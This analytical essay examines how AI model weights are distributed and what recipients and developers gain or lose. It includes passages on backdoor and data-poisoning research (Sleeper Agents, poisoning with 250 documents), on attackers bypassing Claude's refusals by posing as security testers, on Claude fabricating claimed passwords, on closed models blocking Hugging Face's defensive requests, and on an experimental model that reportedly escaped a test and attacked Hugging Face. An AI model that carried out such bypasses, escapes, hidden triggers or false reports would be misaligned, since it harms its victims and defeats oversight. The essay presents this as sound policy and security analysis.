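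Any change to the weights also breaks the link to the original signature. Nvidia's copy of Kimi K3 has different hashes from Moonshot's, so Moonshot's signature could not be used to verify it. A recipient can either trust Nvidia or repeat the conversion and compare the results, which should be feasible here because Nvidia used no additional data. This comparison is much harder after distillation or fine-tuning because it would require repeating a training run. The Atlantic Council warns that people can tamper with weights as they copy, quantise and fine-tune them, and that nobody tracks how a model on a laptop was derived from its original teacher model.

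RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from an American research organisation, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, restricting access to them and monitoring versions. It also recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices. A company can't follow that last recommendation for the models it puts on phones.

### Transfer and loading

A model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. This gives 140 gigabytes for the larger Apertus model. Its developers report 132, probably because they count in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent larger. Dividing a model's size in bits by the connection speed gives the shortest possible transfer time.

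| Model | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights at 2 bits | 0.75 GB | 1 minute | Under 1 second |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | About 4 GB | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 1 hour 27 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 3 hours 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Kimi K3, if every weight took 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 31 hours | 19 minutes |
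| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 21 minutes |

The last size figure comes from Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The scales add about 90 gigabytes to the simple estimate of 1.4 terabytes. The attention weights and other parts stored at higher precision would explain the remaining 70 gigabytes or so of the difference if they totaled about 50 billion weights at 16 bits.

One organisation with a fast connection can manage even the largest of these downloads, but sending a small model to millions of devices moves far more data. A 4-gigabyte file sent to 100 million computers adds up to 400 petabytes, about as much as 256,000 downloads of Kimi K3. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* notes that older machine-learning models typically took up only megabytes.

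Once the files have arrived, the machine copies the weights into its chips' memory. Nvidia needed about 18 minutes to start Kimi K3 on a server with eight of its B300 chips, even with a fast loading program. The weights left limited room in memory for working data. Nvidia tested this set-up with conversations of up to 196,608 tokens, less than a fifth of the model's maximum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient operation. A ministry or company with one such server can therefore run the full model, but with shorter conversations and fewer users.

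To update a model on its own server, an organisation downloads the new version, tests it and directs requests to it. It can keep the old files and switch back if the new version fails. On phones and in browsers, the vendor usually automates these steps.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome and on Android

Gemini Nano is Google's family of small models for personal devices. The Chrome browser uses it for features such as scam detection and a writing aid, and websites can use it for tasks such as summarising a page. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome downloads, updates and removes the model.

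The download normally starts when a website or browser extension first calls a function that depends on the model. Chrome briefly tests the computer's graphics chip to choose between a larger version, such as one with 4 billion weights, and a smaller one with perhaps 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable graphics chip can run the model on their main processor. If the computer meets none of the requirements, Chrome downloads nothing. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026) reports that the models take up about 4 gigabytes but that Chrome wants roughly 20 gigabytes free before installing them.

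Chrome checks for a new version of the model whenever the browser starts. It downloads the complete file each time, because so many weights change between versions that sending only the differences would save little data, and applying them could be slow. The old model keeps working during the download. Chrome then immediately starts sending new requests to the new model.

Some features also use LoRA weights, a small set of additional weights that adapts the main model to one task, such as proofreading. Chrome checks for new LoRA weights daily, so Google can improve one feature without sending out the 4-gigabyte main model again. A new main model always needs a new set of LoRA weights.

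Chrome also removes the model without asking the user if disk space runs low, a company's administrator disables the feature, or the user goes 30 days without meeting certain conditions, which may include using the model. Removal can interrupt a task, and Chrome downloads the model again only when a website or extension requests it, so website developers have to allow for this. Their code also can't check which version of the model is in use, although users can find it on an internal browser page.

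Google decides when to release a version, and Chrome installs it by default. The default installation caused a dispute in May 2026. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff objected that the file appeared on his computer without a request for consent. According to TechBriefly (2026), Google replied that the model uninstalls automatically when the device is short of resources, and that users have been able to disable and remove it since February. Users can therefore refuse the model, but Chrome's documentation describes no way to keep an older version.

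On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs in a system service called AICore. The service downloads and updates the model and keeps one copy that several apps can share. App developers can use the model but depend on Google and the phone's maker for which version they get.

With either system, the text a user gives the model can stay on the device, but some features still send information elsewhere. For example, when Google introduced the scam detection in 2025, the local model extracted warning signs from a suspicious page and Chrome sent them to Google's servers for a final verdict. Apps and websites can also pass a user's text to a larger hosted model, so some AI features may need an internet connection even on a device that has Gemini Nano.

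### Apple's models on devices and in Private Cloud Compute

In June 2026, Apple announced five models for its phones, tablets and computers. It built the models with Google and trained them on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, runs only on Apple's more capable chips, and handles tasks such as dictation and reading text aloud.

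A phone can't keep 20 billion weights in its working memory alongside everything else, so Apple stores them in flash memory, where the phone also keeps photos and apps. Flash memory is slow. If a phone could read 2 gigabytes a second from it and had to fetch a billion 4-bit weights for every token, it would write at most four tokens a second. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model may use different experts for each token and would run into this limit. Apple's model selects a set of experts when it reads the request, loads them into working memory and changes them only periodically as it writes. It uses between 1 billion and 4 billion weights at a time, depending on the task.

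The other three models run in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' requests on servers. One is a general model, one creates and edits images, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software. Requests to these models leave the device, but Apple says it neither stores the data nor has access to it. That promise depends on encryption and on attestation by the servers.

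AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, while Apple designed the other two for its own chips. A request on an iPhone may therefore run on the phone, on a server with Apple chips or on Nvidia hardware at Google, and the user sees the same Siri in each case.

Apple builds the models into its operating systems and decides which model versions to use. Users can postpone an update or turn the AI features off, but they can't replace Apple's model inside Siri. Apple can also change the models on its servers without sending anything to the phone. App developers who rely on Apple's on-device model have to retest their apps when Apple changes the model, much as website developers do with Chrome.

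### A delivery to Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico helps maintain the United States' nuclear weapons. Its most sensitive computers have no connection to the internet, so its staff can't use a model hosted by OpenAI for classified work. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. They installed o3, a successor to o1.

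Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how a representative of OpenAI arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that contained the weights of o3. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, but physical transport is practical for files of this kind. A briefcase that holds 1.56 terabytes and takes a full day to deliver moves data at an average of 144 megabits a second, faster than many office connections. Physical transport also keeps the weights off any outside network during the journey.

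Venado has far more hardware than one copy of a model needs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), it contains 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which combine a processor with an AI chip. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Vox reports that they use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, and that demand was immediately overwhelming.

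The two accounts differ slightly on the timing. Vox writes that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science and that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August. The laboratory's statement of 28 August dates the move to "earlier this year". Both report that a commercial developer's model now runs on a classified network, where it is used to study questions such as how plutonium ages.

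Neither account explains how the laboratory checked the files or who approves a new version. The laboratory could check the files against a hash or signature without an internet connection, as long as it already had the genuine hash or public key. Updates are slower because someone has to bring each new version to the site and the laboratory's staff have to install it. OpenAI would also need their help to withdraw the model.

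## What the recipient gains and loses by running a model locally

Unlike the laboratory at Los Alamos, most organisations can choose between sending their questions to a hosted model and running one themselves. The better choice depends mainly on how busy they would keep their own machine, how secret their data is, and whether the models they can get are good enough for the work.

### Delay

Moving a model's server from California to the next room would shorten a Frankfurt user's wait for a 500-token answer by less than 4 per cent. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 9,000 kilometres away in California takes at least 90 milliseconds. Real routes are less direct, and 150 milliseconds is more typical. Generating the answer takes 3.9 seconds at 128 tokens a second, the speed reported for gpt-oss-120b on an H100.

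Moving the model to a laptop would usually lengthen the wait for an answer. A laptop that runs gpt-oss-120b at 20 tokens a second needs 25 seconds to write 500 tokens. Long inputs widen the difference, because the machine has to process the whole input before it can write anything. Processing a 50,000-token document takes at least 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 seconds on an H100 at 30 per cent of its peak. A laptop with a tenth of that speed needs 17 seconds. Many users will put up with slow writing but not with a long wait before it starts. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding where to run inference, recommends reporting the time to the first token separately from the time between later tokens.

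A nearby model helps most when the answer is short and needed immediately. People in conversation leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, so a network delay of 150 milliseconds makes a voice assistant sound hesitant. A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. A signal takes that long to reach a model 2,000 kilometres away and return, which leaves no time for the calculation. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about four metres in 150 milliseconds, and its mobile connection may drop.

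The car and the robot need the model on board. For the voice assistant, a hosted server in the same region is usually close enough, since a round trip between Basel and Frankfurt adds only a few milliseconds. Delay is often a reason to run a model nearby, but seldom a reason for the recipient to hold the weights.

### Cost

A server costs money even when nobody is using it. Suppose a company runs gpt-oss-120b on a one-H100 server that costs $60 a day, including electricity, maintenance and a share of the purchase price. The $60 is an assumption, but the ratios between the rows of the table below don't depend on it.

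With one user, the chip takes 7.8 milliseconds per token and spends at least 1.5 of them reading 5 gigabytes of weights. With 64 users, each pass through the network produces 64 tokens, but the chip has to read more weights because the router sends different users' tokens to different experts. If the router picks experts evenly, the 64 tokens together use 87 per cent of the experts in each layer. The chip then reads about 56 gigabytes of weights, plus 5 gigabytes of working data if each conversation is 2,000 tokens long. The extra reading adds about 17 milliseconds. If the other overheads stay the same, a pass takes 24.5 milliseconds and the chip produces 2,600 tokens a second, 20 times as many as for one user. Each user still gets about 41 tokens a second.

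| Use of the server | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one hour a day | 0.46 million | $130 |
| One user, 24 hours a day | 11 million | $5.43 |
| 64 users at once, one hour a day | 9.4 million | $6.41 |
| 64 users at once, 12 hours a day | 112 million | $0.53 |

The last server is over 240 times cheaper per token than the first. Batching contributes a factor of 20, and running for more of the day contributes a factor of 12. A hosted service gets both by pooling customers whose busy hours differ. A single office can't easily match this because most of its people stop work at the same time.

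Kakkad and colleagues calculate when one arrangement becomes cheaper than another by treating the monthly cost of each as a fixed sum F plus a cost v per request. Two arrangements cost the same at (F₁ − F₂)/(v₂ − v₁) requests a month. A customer who pays a hosted service by the token has no fixed cost, so the break-even point is the daily cost of the company's own server divided by the hosted price. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), gives DeepSeek's price for its V4 Pro model as $3.48 per million output tokens. At that price, a server that costs $60 a day would have to generate more than 17 million tokens a day to pay off, which takes nearly two hours with 64 users. The threshold is probably higher, because gpt-oss-120b has so few active weights that a host can charge less for it than for V4 Pro.

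Running a model locally costs less when the recipient has already bought the hardware for another purpose, because the added expense is mostly electricity. A laptop that generates 20 tokens a second takes about 14 hours to write a million tokens. If it draws 100 watts and electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 42 cents. Kakkad and colleagues likewise think local inference makes the most economic sense on idle machines, such as a company server that can process documents overnight.

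Prices per token can mislead because some models use more tokens than others for the same job. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren 2026, Lawfare) cites a congressional finding that hosted American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. CAISI instead compared the cost of finished tasks on seven benchmarks, where DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

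Buying a server is also a bet on future prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold of this. A server's owner can get much of that threefold gain by downloading newer models. The rest of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers, and mostly benefits customers who buy inference as they need it. If prices fall fivefold a year, the hosted service will be 25 times cheaper after two years, while the owner's costs will have fallen ninefold. A server that only just broke even at the start would then cost nearly three times as much as the hosted service.

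### Privacy

In January 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it over copyright. The Atlantic Council argues that the order was possible only because OpenAI had the conversations on its servers. It also cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who says that customers of closed models reveal business knowledge through their prompts and corrections, on top of the money they pay.

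With local inference, the prompts, documents and answers can stay on the recipient's machine. A court can still order the recipient to hand over its records, but the recipient decides in advance, within legal limits, which records to keep.

The Atlantic Council's statement that open models on a user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere" is true of the weights, which only take part in a calculation, but often untrue of the system around them. If a lawyer asks a local model whether two companies are free to merge, and the model searches the web for recent news, the search company receives both firms' names from the lawyer's office. Those names may be the most sensitive part of the file. The model's software may also send crash reports to its maker, and the office may copy its logs to a cloud backup.

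Kakkad and colleagues recommend checking that data stays in approved places during failures as well as normal use. They mention that it might leave during retries, log collection and emergency fallbacks. A recipient can start by blocking all outgoing connections and seeing which functions stop working.

Running a model locally keeps data in the building, but the server's administrators can usually read every prompt. A hospital doctor asking about her own illness may have more reason to worry about her employer's IT staff reading the question than about a distant provider reading it.

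### Resilience

A local model keeps working when the internet connection fails, and its supplier can't withdraw it by closing an account. Users of hosted models can lose access if the developer goes out of business or a government intervenes, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order that cut off foreign users.

A hosted model may also refuse a request when the customer urgently needs help. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that when hackers attacked Hugging Face, the company asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then turned to an open-weight GLM model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The absence of refusals also benefits users with bad intentions.

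Local hardware can fail too. A server that is down 2 per cent of the time leaves its users without a model for about a week each year. With two such servers that fail independently, both are down for only about three and a half hours a year. But failures are rarely independent. Kakkad and colleagues point to shared login systems, networks and software faults, any of which can stop several machines at once. If staff log in to a local model through a cloud service, they lose access whenever the connection fails, even though the model is still running on site.

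### Capability

Running a model locally requires its weights, so most recipients have to choose among open-weight models, and the best of these trail the best closed ones. Los Alamos is an exception, because OpenAI installed a closed model there.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open models and state-of-the-art closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, or 7 points.

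The lag is the time between an open-weight model's release and the date a closed model first reached the same score. In data from Epoch AI (2026), Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6 (158.2).

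Epoch AI has also compared Chinese and American models, whether open or closed, on the ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the index for hacking and computer defence. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Epoch AI has separately looked at models that fit on a single consumer gaming chip costing less than $2,500.

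| What trails what | Basis | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | ECI, general ability (Edwards and Emberson) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed models | ECI for cyber tasks (Barry) | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones | ECI, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
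| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models | Earlier frontier scores (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo behind closed models | Earlier frontier scores (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Models on one gaming chip behind the frontier | Two sets of exam questions, a combined index and user votes (Epoch AI) | Up to August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

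Open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. This 18-point gap is compatible with Raschka's 93-day lag if closed models improved quickly in those three months. The article forecasts that the lag will grow to nine months as American chip controls and defences against distillation tighten.

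The estimate that models running on gaming chips lag the leading models by 6 to 12 months is old, and I wouldn't assume it still holds at the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from July 2025, answers 74 per cent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. OpenAI's o1 had reached 75 per cent seven months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Tom's Hardware lists two recent models small enough to run locally, Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini. Both score 20 on the index that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65.

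CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's measured lag behind closed models depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with closed models about two months old. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them had unpublished tasks. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

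| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench, unpublished programming tasks | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, unpublished abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking exercises | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% |

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI chose the values that best fit all the results, assuming that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

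In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and its overall cyber score for the model is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. In the 41 tasks, which involve flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

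How much a lag matters depends on the work. RedMonk argues that open-weight models became good enough for practical use between April and July 2026, judged against the closed models of November 2025. A company can also fine-tune open weights for its own work. Uren reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, and that Airbnb told investigators it found closed models less flexible. A fine-tuned model may do a narrow job better than a more capable general model, but the company has to test this on its own tasks because the indices don't measure it.

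### What the recipient takes on trust

Most developers don't publish their training data. Even with access to the data, nobody could read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, and a model's weights can't be read like a program. Recipients therefore judge a model mainly by testing it, and a test only reveals behaviour that it happens to trigger.

CAISI, for example, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A recipient who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

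Someone can also train a model to misbehave only under a condition that testers have no reason to try. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and then random tokens. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

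Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and the experiments don't show whether so few documents could teach a much larger model something more dangerous. But a developer who wanted to plant a behaviour in its own model could use as many documents as it liked. Hubinger and colleagues planted such a behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, so a recipient can't count on its own fine-tuning to do so.

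Random testing is a weak defence. If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of prompts, n random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/f tests for a 95 per cent chance. If the behaviour appears once in a million prompts, the tester needs about three million tests, and someone would have to recognise the bad answer among them. A service with ten million prompts a day would produce it about ten times daily. Behaviour set off by a secret trigger phrase is even harder to find, because ordinary prompts may never contain the phrase until an attacker uses it.

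The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren finds this part of the report vague and objects that the same could be true of any AI system. I think he is right that the problem is general. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 measured ability and did not look for planted triggers, so they are not evidence that such triggers are present or absent. A Chinese developer may still have different motives from an American one, or face different pressure from its government, and a recipient can reasonably take that into account.

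Uren also says that DoorDash, a food delivery company that uses Chinese models, checks model files against their hashes, accepts only secure file formats, and treats everything the model writes or proposes to do as untrusted. The last precaution helps even if the developer planted a harmful behaviour, since a model that can't make a payment or run code without a separate check can do less damage.

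Customers of hosted models have to trust the developer too, and they know less about what they are using. They can't examine the weights, and the provider can change the model after they have tested it. A recipient who runs the model locally uses the same copy they tested, and can test it as much as their hardware allows.

### Does local inference make a country independent?

Governments have begun to treat these questions as a matter of sovereignty. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to make its own decisions about important AI systems without having to produce everything itself.

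There is a good case for running a model locally. A ministry that depends on a foreign provider can lose its service because of a foreign government's decision, and a foreign court may be able to demand its records. These risks are hard to accept in military analysis or in running a power grid. A ministry with its own copy of the weights can also adapt the model to its own language and laws, as the Swiss have done with Apertus, and no supplier can later undo that work.

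The counterargument is that the weights are only one part of what a country needs. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control the whole chain from minerals and energy to chips, data, models and skilled staff. By their count, the European Union's members lead in every part of the chain except computing hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC donate to Brookings and have an interest in countries continuing to buy from abroad. Brookings says that donors don't influence its findings, and the dependence on foreign chips is in any case easy to verify.

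New models also come from abroad, often on terms that can change. According to @IT, Moonshot set stricter licence conditions for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model while leaving a small one free. Developers are taking longer to release weights after announcing a model, and Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama model. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

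A country that relies on Chinese weights is also exposed to American policy. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, which the United States restricts. Switching to Western open-weight models doesn't fully remove Chinese influence. The Atlantic Council notes that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 in training its open-weight model Inkling.

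I find the reply convincing about future models but less so about the copy a country already has. A hosted service can stop on the day of the order. If a foreign company stops selling chips, the installed ones keep working for years, and the country mainly loses the ability to expand and to replace broken machines. If new weights stop arriving, the old ones work as well as before. A canton that translates documents could manage with them for a long time, but a cyber defence agency could not, because attackers would soon have better models. On the ECI, the best closed models gained more than 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, as much as the average gap between open and closed models.

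Local inference thus gives a country time to find another supplier, provided it has engineers who can install a different model and software that isn't tied to the old one. Tanner and colleagues recommend a similar approach called "managed interdependence", in which governments identify where they depend on others, buy from several suppliers and insist on common standards. Switzerland has gone further than most, since it can train a successor to Apertus itself. But it would do so on Alps, whose AI chips Nvidia designed in the United States and TSMC made in Taiwan.

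## What the developer can still see, change and stop

A ministry that runs a model on its own machines doesn't need the developer's permission each time it uses the model. For the same reason, the developer may never learn what the ministry uses the model for, and may be unable to stop that use. But the developer can keep other forms of control.

### Six powers

A developer that hosts its own model has six powers over it. It can see how people use the model, by reading their requests and the model's answers or by collecting statistics. It can refuse a request, which blocks one task but lets the user do others. It can ban a user. It can correct the model by replacing the weights, or the filters around them, in the copies people are using. It can withdraw the model from everyone. And it can investigate harm afterwards by searching stored records to find out who did what.

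The developer can train the model to decline certain requests. This puts the refusal into the weights, so every copy starts out with it. The developer can also run classifiers, usually smaller models that check requests and answers and block some of them. Classifiers are separate software, and whoever runs the server decides whether to use them.

| Arrangement | See use | Refuse a request | Ban a user | Correct the model | Withdraw it | Investigate after harm |
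|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central hosting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting by the developer in the user's region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within local rules on records |
| Sealed deployment | Only if the machine reports back | Only through safeguards inside the seal | No, the recipient manages accounts | With the recipient's help | With the recipient's help, or by a lock | Only with the recipient's records |
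| Vendor-managed model on a device | Only what the software sends back | Through training and built-in filters | Sometimes, through an account | The vendor can, when the device is online | The vendor can, when the device is online | Little |
| Open weights | No | Only through training, which holders can undo | No | Only in new downloads | Only from the developer's own page | Only with other people's evidence |

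Hosting makes all six powers possible, but a host can give some of them up. In Private Cloud Compute, for example, Apple can still correct the models but says it can't see how people use them.

In a sealed deployment, the recipient's administrators decide which employees get accounts. If the developer learns that an employee is misusing the model, it can complain or refuse to supply the next version.

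On phones and in browsers, the vendor can correct or remove a model without knowing what anyone asked it, as Google can with Gemini Nano. If an application's maker ships someone else's open-weight model, the maker has these powers and the model's developer does not.

A developer that has published its weights can still sue someone who breaks the licence, but it first has to find out about the breach, and winning in court doesn't delete the copies.

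### How Anthropic caught a group of hackers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company found over the next ten days. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, had built software that divided break-ins into small technical tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a handful of them.

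Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around this by telling the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not specify which signal led to the detection. At the attack's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first said thousands a second and corrected the figure a day later.

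Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that flag hacking and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier. It could do all this without withdrawing Claude from its other customers.

The stored records also showed how the group had worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Without Anthropic's records, probably only the attackers would have known this.

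Hosting did not prevent the successful break-ins, and a banned group can open new accounts or move to another model. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, not its use of other tools and models. Its report contains no network addresses, file hashes or similar traces that outsiders could use to check its account or search their own systems for the same group. The basic claim that a host can detect and cut off such use is still plausible, because it follows from how hosting works. There have been other cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 labels of the GTG type to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

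If GTG-1002 had used downloaded weights, its software would have sent the same tasks to the group's own server. The model's developer would have had no account to ban and no requests to examine, and any records would have been on the attackers' disks. The victims could still have found traces of the break-ins in their own logs. Such traces show what an attacker did, but often not which model the attacker used.

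An AI system broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the company's first disclosure said it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face could not answer this itself and had to wait five days, until the model's developer, OpenAI, announced that one of its experimental models had escaped from a test.

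### Two suppliers to the US defence department

Military use is a hard case for developer control. Armed forces don't want a supplier to read their plans or stop their software during an operation, and a developer may object to what they do with its model. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated over this with the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War.

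On 27 February, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on classified use of its model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the model runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI does not put the model on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone). OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and the company can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. If this account is accurate, OpenAI can still monitor use, refuse requests and correct the model. It had accepted much less control at Los Alamos, where its weights run on the laboratory's own isolated supercomputer.

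OpenAI says these arrangements prevent its models from being used for mass surveillance within the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement doesn't allow. That argument is convincing for a drone that has to react within milliseconds or fly without a radio link. But a weapon with a good connection could send an image to a data centre and receive a decision within seconds. Preventing that use depends on the contract, the engineers and the classifiers, which can check a request but not what an officer does with the answer.

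The contract excerpts in OpenAI's statement allow "all lawful purposes" but bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement holds the department to today's rules even if they later change, but the excerpts give a version date only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of people in the United States, including with data bought from companies. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

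Anthropic had much less technical control. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day OpenAI made its deal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

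A memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic denied this in an appeal filing in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's position that it could not see into the deployed model, had no technical means to control it and had no "kill switch".

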